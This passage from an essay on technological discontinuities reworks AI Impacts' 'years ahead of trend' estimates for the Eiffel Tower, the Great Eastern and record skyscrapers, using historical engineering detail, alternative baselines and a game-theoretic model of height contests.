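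Once work resumed, the obelisk rose by about 30 metres a year. It cost 7.1 million francs, including the finishing work still to be done in 1885.

In the all-time series, the previous record was still Lincoln's, and the jump is:

(169.3 − 160) / 0.0137 − 573 = 106 years

On trend, the record would have risen 7.9 metres in the 573 years after Lincoln. The Washington Monument raised it 9.3 metres, so its 106-year lead amounts to about 1.5 metres of extra height. Nobody can now measure Lincoln's spire, and if it was 1.5 metres taller than the usual figure, the discontinuity disappears. At its planned height of 183 metres, the monument would have been about 1,100 years ahead of the trend. It is unexceptional in the standing series, because three churches finished since 1874 had already raised that record to 157.4 metres.

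### The Eiffel Tower

The French government planned a universal exhibition in Paris for 1889, the centenary of the Revolution. Two of Eiffel's engineers, Émile Nouguier and Maurice Koechlin, sketched a 300-metre iron tower for it in June 1884, and the architect Stephen Sauvestre worked on its appearance. The Architecture Professor's *3.9. Early Designs for the 300-M Tower* (2021) describes a rival proposal by the architect Jules Bourdais for a masonry lighthouse of the same height.

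Eiffel argued against stone mainly because of its cost. He estimated that the iron tower would cost 3.2 million francs and a plain 300-metre stone obelisk at least 16 million. If anything, his figure for stone looks low. A copy of the Washington Monument enlarged to 300 metres would contain about 5.6 times as much stone as the original, and its weight would produce a stress of about 35 kilograms per square centimetre, more than in any building he cited.

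The tower's design came from railway bridges. Vogel, in *Elevator Systems of the Eiffel Tower, 1889*, traces it to the Garabit Viaduct in southern France, which Eiffel's firm built between 1880 and 1884. The viaduct's tallest piers were only about 60 metres high, but the firm's studies showed that piers could be much higher, and its engineers later designed a 120-metre pier, which was never built.

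Taller piers needed wider bases, which made the diagonal bars bracing their legs longer. Long bars bend easily, so they had to be thick, and thick bars catch more wind. Nouguier and Koechlin avoided most of this bracing by curving the legs. At any level, lines that continue the legs upward meet where the total wind force on everything above that level acts. The legs can then carry the wind force along their length, without diagonals between them. Deep belts of ironwork at the first two platforms tie the four legs together, and a little above the second platform the legs are close enough for ordinary bracing.

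Weidman and Pinelis wrote this rule as an equation and found that its solution is an exponential curve. The tower's actual outline consists of two such curves. The lower one flares more widely because Eiffel's firm added a margin of safety there against winds that nobody could yet calculate well.

The engineers calculated that wind would exert an overturning moment of about 300,000 tonne-metres on the Eiffel Tower, assuming a pressure of 300 kilograms per square metre and treating almost the whole tower as solid. The 1885 design weighed 6,500 tonnes and its legs stood 100 metres apart, so its weight would resist overturning with a moment of 6,500 × 50 = 325,000 tonne-metres. The tower would stand without being tied down, but they anchored the legs anyway. Because uneven settling could make the tower lean, the builders left room for a hydraulic press under each of the 16 columns in the legs,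 to raise a column slightly and slip in a thin steel plate.

Eiffel signed the contract in January 1887, and his firm finished the tower on 31 March 1889, a little over two years later. He had expected assembly to take a year. In *La Tour Eiffel*, Eiffel (1887) estimated the cost at five to six million francs, but Weidman and Pinelis give a final cost of $1.6 million, or about eight million francs at the exchange rate of the time. That is still half his minimum estimate for a stone tower, and only slightly more than the Washington Monument cost.

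The state contributed 1.5 million francs. Eiffel was to recover the rest from visitors during the exhibition and for twenty years afterwards. After that, the city of Paris could do what it liked with the tower. According to CNRS News, Eiffel saved it by showing its value as a radio mast and for scientific experiments.

### Two figures for one jump

In both of AI Impacts' series, the record rose from 169.3 metres in 1884 to 300 metres in 1889. The two scores differ because the researchers used different prior rates.

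In the all-time series, the prior trend runs from 5 metres in 10,000 BC to the Washington Monument:

prior rate = (169.3 − 5) / 11,884 = 0.0138 metres a year

years ahead = (300 − 169.3) / 0.0138 − 5 = about 9,450

In the standing series, the researchers judged that a new trend had begun with St Nikolai in 1874:

prior rate = (169.3 − 147.3) / 10 = 2.2 metres a year

years ahead = (300 − 169.3) / 2.2 − 5 = 54

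The second rate is about 160 times the first. Counting only standing structures reduces the jump because it brings in the churches of the 1870s, which make height appear to have been growing quickly already. The long baseline would still give a jump of 9,450 years in that series. Other starting points are possible in both series.

| Baseline, ending in 1884 | Rate (m a year) | Years ahead, linear | Years ahead, exponential |
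|---|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BC (AI Impacts, all-time) | 0.0138 | 9,450 | 1,925 |
| From the Great Pyramid, 2570 BC | 0.0051 | 25,640 | 17,700 |
| From Lincoln, 1311 | 0.016 | 8,050 | 5,800 |
| From Strasbourg, 1647 (standing) | 0.115 | 1,130 | 770 |
| From St Nikolai, 1874 (AI Impacts, standing) | 2.2 | 54 | 36 |

Grace counts only the 54-year figure as robust. That is reasonable, since a record that had scarcely moved for centuries offers no real trend to depart from, but the 54 years rest on four records from a single decade, three of them set by churches shorter than Lincoln Cathedral had been. The safest description is the difference in height, because the Eiffel Tower was 77 percent taller than any earlier structure whichever baseline is chosen.

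### The unbuilt thousand-foot towers

Long before Eiffel built his tower, engineers had proposed others of about the same height, 1,000 feet (305 metres). If they could have built one, the timing of the jump in height depended more on money and will than on invention.

Richard Trevithick, the Cornish engineer who built the first steam railway locomotive, proposed a gilded cast-iron column in 1832 to celebrate the Reform Act, which had widened the right to vote. His son Francis printed the specification in *Life of Richard Trevithick*. The column was to be a hollow cone, 100 feet across at the base and 12 at the top, made of 1,500 iron plates with round openings to let the wind through. Trevithick expected it to weigh 6,000 tons, cost £80,000 and take less than six months to put up. Visitors would ride to the top on a piston driven by compressed air. The design reached King William IV in March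 1833, but Trevithick died the next month and the column was never built.

Later engineers thought little of Trevithick's plan. Vogel thinks it was probably fortunate for Trevithick's reputation that the plan went no further. Scientific American Supplement's *The First Project for a One Thousand Foot Tower* quotes the 1887 bulletin of the French Society of Civil Engineers, which called the plan a sketch. The bulletin used the gap between that sketch and Eiffel's worked-out project to show how far metal construction had progressed in fifty years.

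A rough check supports them. The column could have borne its own weight, because cast iron is very strong in compression, but wind would have been a problem. Applying Eiffel's wind pressure of 300 kilograms per square metre to the column's outline, treated as solid, gives an overturning moment of about 176,000 tonne-metres, while the column's weight could resist only about 93,000. Even if the openings and the round shape had halved the load, the wind would have stretched the iron on the windward side, and cast iron is weak in tension. Trevithick's specification contains no calculation of the wind load.

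The American firm Clarke, Reeves and Company made a much better proposal for a tower at the Centennial Exhibition of 1876 in Philadelphia. The firm built bridges and elevated railways, and it planned to use the same wrought-iron columns for the tower, with diagonal bracing in every direction. The tower would have tapered from 150 feet across at the base to about 30 feet at the top, around a central tube with four lifts.

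*A Yankee Babel*, an 1874 newspaper reprint of *Scientific American*'s description, reports the designers' calculation that a wind pressure of 50 pounds per square foot (244 kilograms per square metre) would not strain the lowest columns beyond 5,000 pounds per square inch (about 350 kilograms per square centimetre). The firm assumed a somewhat weaker wind than Eiffel did but allowed only about a third of his maximum stress. It expected to finish in a year for a million dollars. Both estimates were probably too low, as Eiffel's were.

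Vogel thinks the project had "genuine promise" and was based on sound theory and practical experience, but that the fair's sponsors hesitated at such a bold scheme. The Architecture Professor's *5.5. The 1000’ High Iron Tower* (2020) blames the bankruptcy of the Philadelphia financier Jay Cooke, whose bank failed in September 1873 and set off a financial panic. The two explanations are compatible, and neither is a technical objection. *The Great Philadelphia Centennial Tower*, an 1874 article in New Zealand's *Nelson Evening Mail*, concluded that the tower would only help the Americans make a name for themselves.

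Eiffel thought that engineers had become able only in recent years to calculate reliably enough, and work iron precisely enough, to attempt such a tower. He was defending the tower against a protest by well-known artists and writers, and he had an interest in presenting it as the summit of modern science. But "recent years" in 1887 could easily include 1874. The protesters attacked the tower as ugly and useless. Vogel found remarkably little criticism of its feasibility, although one professor of mathematics calculated that the legs would buckle before it was finished.

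The evidence suggests that engineers could have built a 1,000-foot tower about fifteen years before Eiffel did, but probably not in the 1830s. They developed the ability gradually by building bridges and viaducts, where they had no reason to pursue height alone. None of that progress showed up in record heights until someone agreed to pay for a tower. Eiffel had an exhibition whose organizers wanted a spectacle, a government subsidy and twenty years of ticket sales. In Vogel's opinion, his reputation also persuaded the exhibition's commission to accept a plan it would have rejected from a lesser engineer.

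If the Philadelphia tower had opened in early 1876, it would have been about 10,000 years ahead in the all-time series, much like the Eiffel Tower. In the standing series it would have been about 13,100 years ahead, because St Nikolai would have been the only recent record, leaving no fast trend to compare it with. The small figure of 54 years therefore depends on three more tall structures that happened to go up while the iron tower lacked a sponsor.

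### After 1889

Others immediately tried to build a tower taller than Eiffel's. A London company offered 500 guineas for the best design, and Lynde published the entries in *Great Tower for London* (1890). There were 68 of them, from nine countries, according to Parisian Fields' *A Doomed Attempt at Out-Eiffelling Eiffel* (2014). The winning design called for a 1,200-foot tower with a 90-bedroom hotel. Builders at Wembley completed only the lowest stage, which was demolished in the 1900s.

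The Eiffel Tower's height record stood for 41 years, until the Chrysler Building in New York passed it in 1930. If record heights had kept growing at the 1874 to 1884 rate of 2.2 metres a year, they would not have reached the tower's 300 metres until 1943.

Church builders stayed with stone and with the old range of heights. Ulm Minster in Germany reached 161.5 metres in 1890 and remained the tallest church for 135 years. The Sagrada Família in Barcelona, under construction since 1882, passed it at the end of October 2025, when its central tower reached 162.9 metres (Aleteia, *Spain's Sagrada Familia reaches its full height*, 2026). The tower reached its final height of 172.5 metres on 20 February 2026 (Catalan News, *Sagrada Família reaches final height of 172.5 metres as cross is installed*, 2026).

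The Sagrada Família is now three metres taller than the Washington Monument and a little over half the height of the Eiffel Tower. In an all-time series for churches, the record height would grow by 1.5 metres between Lincoln in 1311 and Ulm in 1890, so the formula would put the basilica about 4,100 years ahead of trend, after 144 years of construction in public view.

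## The Great Eastern and the growth of ships before and after it

The Great Eastern, built thirty years before the Eiffel Tower, was 211 metres long, about three-quarters longer than any earlier steamship. Iron made this increase possible. The tower exceeded the height of earlier structures by almost the same proportion. Because the ship was also wider and deeper than its predecessors, the increase in capacity was much larger, to about six times that of the largest warship.

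### Brunel's argument for size

Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the engineer of the Great Western Railway, designed the Great Eastern. He had already designed the wooden Great Western, which began regular steam crossings of the Atlantic in 1838, and the iron Great Britain of 1843. He made his argument for large steamships in 1836, and his son Isambard printed it in *The Life of Isambard Kingdom Brunel, Civil Engineer* (1870).

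A ship's capacity grows with the cube of its dimensions, while the resistance of the water grows roughly with the square. A steamer of twice the tonnage is 26 percent longer, wider and deeper, and meets about 59 percent more resistance at the same speed. It can carry twice the coal but burns only about 1.6 times as much per mile. In general:

range = coal carried / coal burned per mile ∝ length³ / length² = length

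If hull shape, speed, engine efficiency and the share of the hull that holds coal stay the same, a ship twice as long can steam twice as far and burns half as much coal per ton carried over a given distance. Brunel's rule that resistance grows with the square of length is only an approximation. Friction depends on the wetted surface, which does grow with the square of length, but a ship also spends power on making waves. At a given speed, a longer hull loses proportionately less power to waves, so the rule probably understated the advantage of size.

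The science writer Dionysius Lardner attacked the plan for the Great Western in a lecture at Bristol in 1836. According to *The Times*, he calculated that a steamer of 1,600 tons could cover at most 2,080 miles before it needed more coal, which was not far enough to reach New York directly. The Great Western made the crossing less than two years later. The printed figures are also inconsistent, since 400 horsepower at 2⅓ tons of coal per horsepower comes to 933 tons, not the 1,348 he gave.

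In 1852 Brunel applied the same reasoning to India and Australia. Steamers on those routes lost time and money at coaling stations, so he proposed a ship that could carry all its own coal. He told the directors of the Eastern Steam Navigation Company that a line of such ships would need no more capital or fuel than a line of ordinary ones. He said the line would carry twice as many passengers each year, in about half the time, and two or three times as much cargo.

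Brunel expected the ship to burn about 200 tons of coal a day and to reach Australia in 36 days. A round trip would therefore take about 14,400 tons of coal, more than twice the weight of the navy's largest warship in 1852. His first sketch was for a hull of 600 by 70 feet. The ship also had to be able to serve Calcutta, on the Hooghly River, where pilots disagreed about whether a ship could draw 21 feet of water or 24. Because the river limited how deep the hull could be, it had to be long and wide. The final dimensions were 680 by 83 feet, or 692 feet long including the overhanging ends.

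Brunel wrote that a ship's size was "limited only by the extent of demand for freight" and by the ports it had to use. Both limits were tighter than he expected. His rule gives the distance a large ship can cover but doesn't account for whether there is enough freight to fill it. Smaller steamers could already carry enough coal to cross the Atlantic, so a very large ship's only advantage there was a lower cost per ton when it sailed full.

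Better engines could also give a ship long range without great size. In 1866 the Liverpool shipowner Alfred Holt began sending steamers of little more than 2,000 tons to China. Their compound engines, which used the same steam twice, could take them to Mauritius, about 8,500 miles away, without recoaling.

### A hull built like a bridge

A ship in waves bends like a beam. When a crest is under the middle, the two ends droop, and when there is a crest under each end, the middle sags. For ships of the same shape, in waves as long as the ship, the stress grows in proportion to length:

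bending stress ∝ weight × length / strength of cross-section ∝ length³ × length / length³ = length

An exact copy of the liner Persia, scaled up to the length of the Great Eastern, would therefore have had to bear about 1.75 times as much stress as the original.

Wooden hulls withstand such bending poorly because they are made of thousands of pieces that work loose at the joints. AI Impacts cites the frigates Mersey and Orlando, which were about 335 feet (102 metres) long. The strain opened their seams, and Orlando showed signs of structural failure after a voyage to the United States in 1863. The navy's largest wooden battleships needed iron straps inside the hull. No shipbuilder could have expected to build a wooden ship twice as long as these.

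Brunel used a structure from railway bridges, as Eiffel's engineers later did. The Britannia Bridge in Wales carried trains through long iron tubes with hollow cells along the top and bottom. The Great Eastern likewise had a cellular upper deck and a double bottom, connected by two lengthwise walls, each 350 feet long. The two skins of the double bottom were nearly three feet apart, with iron webs running lengthwise between them, and both skins continued up the sides to about six feet above the water. Crosswise walls, or bulkheads, divided the hull into watertight compartments.

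Brunel complained that nearly 20 percent of the weight of ordinary iron ships went into frames that helped builders assemble the hull but did little to strengthen it. He allowed iron only where it would bear a load. He saved 40 tons of iron and about £1,200 by leaving out one kind of filling strip between plates, and he reckoned that 40 more tons of cargo would earn at least £3,000 a year.

The ship had two sets of engines, one for a pair of paddle wheels and the other for a screw propeller. The paddle engines alone produced 3,150 horsepower, twice as much as any earlier marine engine, according to the Science Museum's *Model paddle wheel engines of the SS 'Great Eastern'*. The screw engines were larger. The ship came close to its specification. It averaged about 13½ knots on the Atlantic, and on two crossings it averaged 14, the speed Brunel had forecast for the longer voyages.

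### The launch, the losses and the cables

No customer had ordered the Great Eastern. According to Cartwright's *SS Great Eastern*, the government gave the mail contract for the East to a rival company in March 1852, and the Australian Mail Company chose two smaller ships. By December 1853 the promoters had placed 40,000 shares of £20 each, but the first instalment raised only £120,000, according to *History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications*.

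The naval architect John Scott Russell built the hull at Millwall, on the Thames in London. *Brunel's SS Great Eastern* (Ramold, 2023) puts the estimate for the project at £500,000, Russell's bid at about £370,000 and the final cost at £750,000. Russell went bankrupt in 1856 with the ship half finished.

The hull was too long to launch end-on into the river, so Brunel had it built parallel to the bank and tried to slide it in sideways. On 3 November 1857 a braking winch spun out of control and killed a workman, and the hull stuck on its iron rails. Brunel's men pushed and pulled at it for nearly three months before it floated on 31 January 1858. Cartwright puts the budget for the launch at £14,000 and the cost at £120,000, which is as much as the first instalment on the shares had raised.

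The company collapsed later that year, and a new one took over the ship. In September 1859 an explosion on its first trip killed five men, and Brunel died within days.

The new owners ran the ship across the Atlantic, where its great range had no value. It had room for 4,000 passengers, but only 35 paid for the first crossing in June 1860. Lebiedowski (2005), in *The Technological Origins of the Modern Ocean Liners*, blames bad management and the choice of route. Brunel had designed the ship for warm seas, so it had no heating. Lebiedowski found no record of why the owners never tried the route to Australia.

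Accounts differ on how badly the Great Eastern rolled. Brunel's son wrote that its deck stayed steady in gales that made other ships roll and pitch, and that when it did roll, the motion was slow and easy. Lebiedowski reports rolls of up to 48 degrees and considers rolling perhaps the worst fault of the design. The son was defending his father's work, but the two may also be describing different conditions. In a gale in September 1861, for example, the sea tore off both paddle wheels and the rudder failed, which left the ship broadside to the waves.

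The ship's draught contributed to another expensive accident. The usual entrance to New York was too shallow for the fully loaded ship, so its captains approached through Long Island Sound. In August 1862 it struck an uncharted rock there, which tore a hole about 80 feet long and 10 feet wide in the outer skin. The inner skin held, and most passengers landed without knowing what had happened. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Great Eastern* notes that no dock or harbour in the world was big enough for the ship. Engineers had to repair it afloat, from a wooden chamber that they fastened against the hull and pumped dry.

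The Great Eastern made nine round trips across the Atlantic between 1860 and 1863, and its owners sold it in 1864. Cartwright gives the price as £20,000, less than 3 percent of what the ship had cost to build.

The Great Eastern was then used to lay telegraph cables. It was large enough to carry an entire transatlantic cable, which was awkward to divide between ships. Its first attempt failed in 1865 when the cable broke in mid-ocean. In 1866 the crew laid a complete cable, then recovered the broken one and finished it too. They later laid cables from France to America and from Bombay to Aden. Smaller ships designed for laying cable took over this work in the 1870s.

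In 1888 a scrap company bought the Great Eastern for £16,000 and, by Lebiedowski's figures, sold its parts for £58,000. *Scientific American* called this the only profit any owner had made from the ship, although Brunel's son had described the cable-laying years as prosperous. Breaking up the ship took 200 men nearly two years, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Great Eastern (1858); Passenger vessel; Liner*.

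### Warships from 1637 and the change to iron

AI Impacts' series of Royal Navy warships begins in 1637 with the Sovereign of the Seas, at 1,522 tons by builder's old measurement. Fleets at that time were starting to fight in lines, where each ship had to withstand the enemy ship opposite it. Larger ships carried more guns and were harder to sink, so the navy had a steady reason to build bigger ones.

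| Period | First and last ship | Tons | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1637–1804 | Sovereign of the Seas to Hibernia | 1,522 to 2,530 | 0.3% |
| 1804–1839 | Hibernia to Queen | 2,530 to 3,104 | 0.6% |
| 1839–1855 | Queen to Marlborough | 3,104 to 3,853 | 1.4% |
| 1855–1876 | Marlborough to Inflexible | 3,853 to 8,946 | 4.1% |

The navy's largest ships were growing faster well before it built them in iron. AI Impacts found no dramatically new technology in the Ville de Paris, the Hibernia or the Queen, three wooden ships that it scores as 25 to 41 years ahead of the trend in tonnage. The Duke of Wellington of 1852 was the first steam-powered ship in this series. The navy had used steam in smaller vessels for decades, but paddle boxes would have taken up too much of a battleship's side, where the guns were. The screw propeller made paddle boxes unnecessary. Shipwrights cut the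 half-built Duke of Wellington apart and lengthened it by 30 feet to fit its engines.

HMS Warrior was launched in 1860, two years after the Great Eastern. It was one of the first two warships with both an iron hull and armour, and the navy ordered it in response to the French Gloire, which had armour on a wooden hull. Isaac Watts, the navy's chief constructor, designed it, although some writers see the influence of Russell, who had argued for iron warships during the 1850s. Iron explains much of the size of both the Great Eastern and the Warrior, but that does not show that one led to the other.

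The largest earlier warship was the wooden Howe, launched in 1860 at 4,236 tons. Warrior measured 6,039, and the calculation is:

prior rate = ln(4,236 / 1,522) / 223 = 0.00459 a year

years ahead = ln(6,039 / 4,236) / 0.00459 − 0 = 77

AI Impacts puts the jump at 59 years by displacement. The estimate again depends a good deal on the baseline, since tonnage growth from 1804 gives 39 years and tonnage growth from 1839 gives 24. Warrior was a record only among warships, because the much larger Great Eastern was already afloat.

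By 1863 the warships Achilles and Minotaur were larger than Warrior, and the Inflexible reached 8,946 tons in 1876 (one AI Impacts table misdates it to 1867). Warrior was therefore an early example of a new kind of warship, while no other ship came close to the Great Eastern's size for decades.

### Reworking the 416 years

The largest warship before the Great Eastern was the Marlborough of 1855. AI Impacts uses the average exponential growth between 1637 and that ship:

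prior rate = ln(3,853 / 1,522) / 218 = 0.00426 a year

years ahead = ln(22,990 / 3,853) / 0.00426 − 3 = 416

This rate is about 0.4 percent a year, less than a third of the rate at which warships had grown since 1839. A baseline from 1804 reduces the jump to 214 years, and one from 1839 to 129.

AI Impacts defends using warships on the grounds that the largest liner of 1855, the Persia, was hardly bigger than the warships. The Persia measured 3,996 tons, compared with 3,853 for the Marlborough, and replacing the Marlborough with it lowers the 416-year figure only to 392 years.

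The American liner Adriatic, which entered service in 1857, between the Persia and the Great Eastern, was only slightly larger than the Persia. AI Impacts knew of no ship from that interval that was larger than the Persia.

The defence works for the ship's size measured against a baseline that starts in 1637, but it does not show that 1637 is the right place to start. A shipowner in 1852 had good reason to look at recent steamers and little reason to consider how fast sailing warships had grown under Charles II.

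The Great Western is the natural start of a series of large ocean steamers. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* gives it 1,340 gross tons, while others give about 1,700. The Great Britain had 3,270, the Adriatic about 3,670 and the Great Eastern 18,915. With the lower figure for the Great Western, the calculation is:

prior rate = ln(3,670 / 1,340) / 19 = 0.0530 a year

years ahead = ln(18,915 / 3,670) / 0.0530 − 1 = 30

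With the higher figure, the jump is 39 years. If the baseline starts with the Great Britain in 1843, the jump is 198 years, because liners grew by only 12 percent over the next fourteen years.

| Baseline | Growth a year | Years ahead | Year the trend reaches the Great Eastern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warships from 1637 (AI Impacts) | 0.4% | 416 | 2274 |
| Warships from 1804 | 0.8% | 214 | 2072 |
| Warships from 1839 | 1.4% | 129 | 1987 |
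| Passenger steamers from 1843 | 0.8% | 198 | 2056 |
| Passenger steamers from 1838, Great Western at 1,700 tons | 4.1% | 39 | 1897 |
| Passenger steamers from 1838, Great Western at 1,340 tons | 5.4% | 30 | 1888 |

Shipbuilders passed the Great Eastern's gross tonnage in 1901. The two baselines from 1838 come closest to predicting this date, and the record for other liners did grow by about 4 percent a year between 1857 and 1901. The baselines' accuracy is partly luck. The Great Britain accounts for well over four-fifths of the growth between 1838 and 1857, so extrapolating from 1838 means counting Brunel's previous jump as ordinary progress. Someone extrapolating in 1858 from the preceding fourteen years would have expected much slower growth.

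The displacement figure of 407 years may also be too high. AI Impacts uses 32,160 tons for the Great Eastern, but Brunel's son gives 27,419 tons at a draught of 30 feet, the greatest in his table of dimensions. Using his figure would shorten the jump by about 40 years. The ship did reach 32,724 tons in 1869, when it left England for Bombay overloaded with coal and cable.

The jump in length was smaller. Sempere, in *Discontinuous Progress in technological trends*, used passenger ships because they were usually the largest ships until the First World War, and put the Great Eastern about 40 years ahead. This matches the 41 years its length record stood, from 1858 to 1899. The years-ahead formula gives similar results. The longest steamer grew from about 72 to 119 metres between the Great Western and the Persia, which puts the Great Eastern 30 years ahead on a linear trend and 16 on an exponential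 one. If the baseline starts with the Great Britain, at 98 metres, the figures are 50 and 32 years.

Reasonable choices can lead to any of these results, which range from 16 to 416 years. The Great Eastern was a large departure from earlier ships on every measure, but "four centuries of progress" describes the slow growth of sailing warships more than the steamship.

### A curve that reaches infinity

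AI Impacts also tried a hyperbolic trend, in which 1 / tonnage³ falls by a fixed amount each year. It fell from 2.84 × 10⁻¹⁰ in 1637 to 1.75 × 10⁻¹¹ in 1855, or about 1.22 × 10⁻¹² a year. At that rate it would reach zero in about 1869, when the predicted tonnage would become infinite.

On this trend, the Great Eastern was only 11 years ahead by tonnage and 13 by displacement. But no ship launched in 1858 could have been much further ahead, because the curve rises without limit by 1869. Even a ship of a million tons would have been 11 years ahead. The curve predicts about 4,170 tons for 1858, so the Great Eastern was still more than five times the predicted tonnage.

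The result also depends on the power of tonnage in the formula. If 1 / tonnage falls steadily instead of 1 / tonnage³, the curve through the same two warships reaches infinity in 1997 and puts the Great Eastern 115 years ahead. AI Impacts gives no reason why ship sizes should follow one hyperbola and not the other, and it acknowledges that the low scores near 1869 are unsurprising. Real ships soon fell short of the original curve's infinite tonnage, since the Inflexible had 8,946 tons in 1876. The hyperbola is a useful reminder that growth was accelerating, which a constant rate from 1637 hides, but it is weak evidence that the Great Eastern was close to any trend.

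### Earlier giants

Rulers had ordered exceptional ships long before Brunel. In about 240 BC, King Hieron II of Syracuse had the Syracusia built under Archimedes' supervision. It carried grain and had mosaics, gardens and a gymnasium. Hieron gave it to the king of Egypt after learning that many harbours could not take it safely.

The only detailed description of the Syracusia comes from a writer called Moschion, whom Athenaeus quoted more than four centuries later. It doesn't give the ship's length, but the cargo it lists adds up to about 2,000 or 4,000 tons, depending on which measure of grain Moschion meant.

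In the same century, Ptolemy IV of Egypt had a palace barge, the Thalamegos, built for the Nile. Sempere gives its length as 115 metres and says no European ship surpassed this before the Great Eastern, although the Persia was slightly longer. In the ancient description, the barge is half a stade long, which is usually about 90 metres. As a river barge, it also did not have to survive ocean waves. According to Chinese histories, some fifteenth-century treasure ships were more than 120 metres long, but many naval historians doubt that wooden hulls of that length could have gone to sea.

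The evidence is better for Henry V's Grace Dieu of 1418. Royal accounts list it at about 1,400 tons, a Florentine captain measured it in 1430, and part of its hull still lies in the River Hamble in southern England. Henry wanted it to fight the tall Genoese ships that served France, but England had won control of the Channel before the ship was ready. It made one known voyage, and in 1439 it burned after lightning struck it at its moorings. The navy's series begins two centuries later with a ship of roughly the same tonnage.

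These ships make long baselines even less reliable. If the Grace Dieu's 1,400 tons is comparable with the later tonnages, a baseline starting in 1418 puts the Great Eastern about 770 years ahead of the trend. A baseline starting with the Syracusia puts it more than 5,000 years ahead if the Syracusia was 2,000 tons. If the Syracusia was 4,000 tons, it was as large as the Persia, and there is no growth to extrapolate.

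### What later shipbuilders used

Historians have often called the Great Eastern a failure, or a ship too far ahead of its time. One of them, John Guthrie, thought it simply had more of everything that other ships had. Lebiedowski argues that it was a technical success and an important step towards the large liners of the twentieth century. He points to its cellular bottom, watertight compartments and ribless iron hull, and says it proved that such a long ship would not break in half on the waves.

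The last point is the best supported, because the hull survived storms, a reef and years of heavy cable work. The evidence for direct influence is more mixed. Double bottoms and bulkheads became standard in large ships, but builders were slow to copy the double sides. After the Titanic sank in 1912, *Scientific American* held up the Great Eastern as a model for designers to follow, which implies they had not. Lengthwise framing became common only in the twentieth century, when shipbuilders adopted it for tankers. Lebiedowski does not claim that large liners depended on Brunel's ship.

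Other liners were still smaller than the Great Eastern decades after its launch. The City of Paris, finished in 1889, measured 10,499 gross tons, a little over half the Great Eastern's tonnage. The Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse reached 14,349 in 1897.

The British liner Oceanic passed the Great Eastern in length in 1899, at 705 feet, but it was smaller in volume, at 17,274 gross tons. The Celtic, which was also longer than the Great Eastern, took the tonnage record in 1901 with about 20,900 gross tons. This contradicts Cartwright's claim that the Great Eastern remained the largest passenger ship for 49 years, until the Lusitania. The Great Eastern's longest-lasting record was its capacity of 4,000 passengers, which stood until the German liner Imperator entered service in 1913.

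## Skyscrapers: competition for the title of tallest building

Brunel wanted a large ship because he expected it to carry people and freight more cheaply. Builders of record skyscrapers have often also wanted publicity, which the owner of the world's tallest building gets even if the upper floors lose money. If builders choose heights based on rents, the record should rise roughly as cities grow richer. But a builder competing for the title can push the record far beyond that level while everyone else keeps building to ordinary heights.

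### The most profitable height

Every extra floor brings in rent, and tenants usually pay more for a high floor than for a low one. But the cost of each floor also rises with height. A taller building needs stronger foundations, heavier columns and more bracing against the wind. It also holds more people, so it needs more lifts, and each lift shaft takes up rentable space on the floors it passes through. *The skyscraper revolution* (Ahlfeldt, Baum-Snow and Jedwab, 2023) found that buildings over 55 metres cost about twice as much per unit of floor area as shorter ones.

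The economic height of a building is the height that maximizes the developer's profit, at which one more floor would add exactly as much cost as revenue. Any floors above that height cost the developer more than they bring in.

The economist W. C. Clark and the architect J. L. Kingston published the classic calculation of the most profitable height for a skyscraper in 1930. Barr (2018) describes how they designed an imaginary office building on a large plot opposite Grand Central Station in New York, priced everything from bricks to lifts, and compared the total with the rents. The return was highest, at 10.25 percent a year, for a building of 63 storeys. It was only slightly lower at 75 storeys, at 10.06 percent, but *Skyscraper Height* (Barr (2008)) gives the return at 100 storeys as 7.08 percent, nearly a third below the maximum.

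Clark and Kingston assumed that land cost $200 a square foot. Helsley and Strange (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Skyscrapers*, report that the price would have had to double for 75 storeys to be the best choice. Expensive land favours height in this calculation because Clark and Kingston maximised the percentage return on the whole investment, and a taller building spreads the price of the land over more floors.

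The height that maximises percentage return can be lower than the height that maximises profit. At 63 storeys, one more floor would have earned about 10 percent, so a developer who could borrow at 6 percent would have gained by building higher. But Barr notes that the boom of the late 1920s may have inflated rents and land values, which would make the estimate of 63 storeys too high. The American Institute of Steel Construction, which had an interest in tall buildings, paid for the study.

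Very few skyscrapers come near the record height. Of the 4,162 buildings of at least 150 metres that Barr counted for the years 1960 to 2017, 68 percent were below 200 metres and only 23 reached 400 metres.

### A prize for being tallest

Helsley and Strange, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2008, added a prize to the usual economics of building. Two developers each own a plot and choose a height. One plot is in a slightly better location, so its economic height is greater. Each developer receives:

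payoff = profit from the building + v, if the building is strictly the tallest

Here v is the value of being tallest, apart from rent. It may come from pride, advertising, or showing rivals and customers that a company is strong.

Suppose that a floor brings developer A $1.2 million over the life of the building and developer B, whose plot is worse, $1 million. A building of h floors costs h²/100 million dollars. Without a prize, the profits in millions of dollars are:

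- A: 1.2h − h²/100, highest at 60 floors, where it is 36
- B: h − h²/100, highest at 50 floors, where it is 25

With these costs, building d floors above the economic height reduces profit by d²/100 million dollars. If being tallest is worth $9 million, B will build up to 30 floors above that height to win, because 30²/100 = 9. B will therefore never build above 80 floors.

If A builds first, its best choice is 80 floors. This costs A $4 million in lost profit but secures the $9 million prize. B cannot gain by going higher, so it builds 50 floors, as it would without a contest. The contest widens the gap between the two buildings from 10 floors to 30.

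| Situation | A's floors | B's floors | A's payoff ($ million) | B's payoff ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prize | 60 | 50 | 36 | 25 |
| Prize, A builds first | 80 | 50 | 41 | 25 |
| Prize, B builds first | 60 | 50 | 45 | 25 |
| Prize, both choose at once | 70 on average | 60 on average | 41 on average | 25 on average |

Part of the prize is wasted on unprofitable floors. If the two plots were equally good, the first builder would have to waste the whole $9 million this way to deter the other. The order of building also matters. If B builds first, it settles for 50 floors because it knows that A can always outbid it, and A wins without adding any unprofitable floors.

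When both builders choose at once, each has to be unpredictable. If their heights were fixed, A would want to win more cheaply, and B would not pay for extra floors just to lose. In the example, B gives up and builds 50 floors with probability 5/9, and otherwise picks a height between 60 and 80. (The formulas printed in the 2007 manuscript mix up the two builders' terms, but these figures satisfy the conditions used to derive the formulas.) As the number of identical competitors grows, each has a smaller chance of winning and adds less extra height.

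In the model, a record can jump while ordinary building stays the same. When A builds first, the tallest building gains 20 floors and the runner-up gains none.

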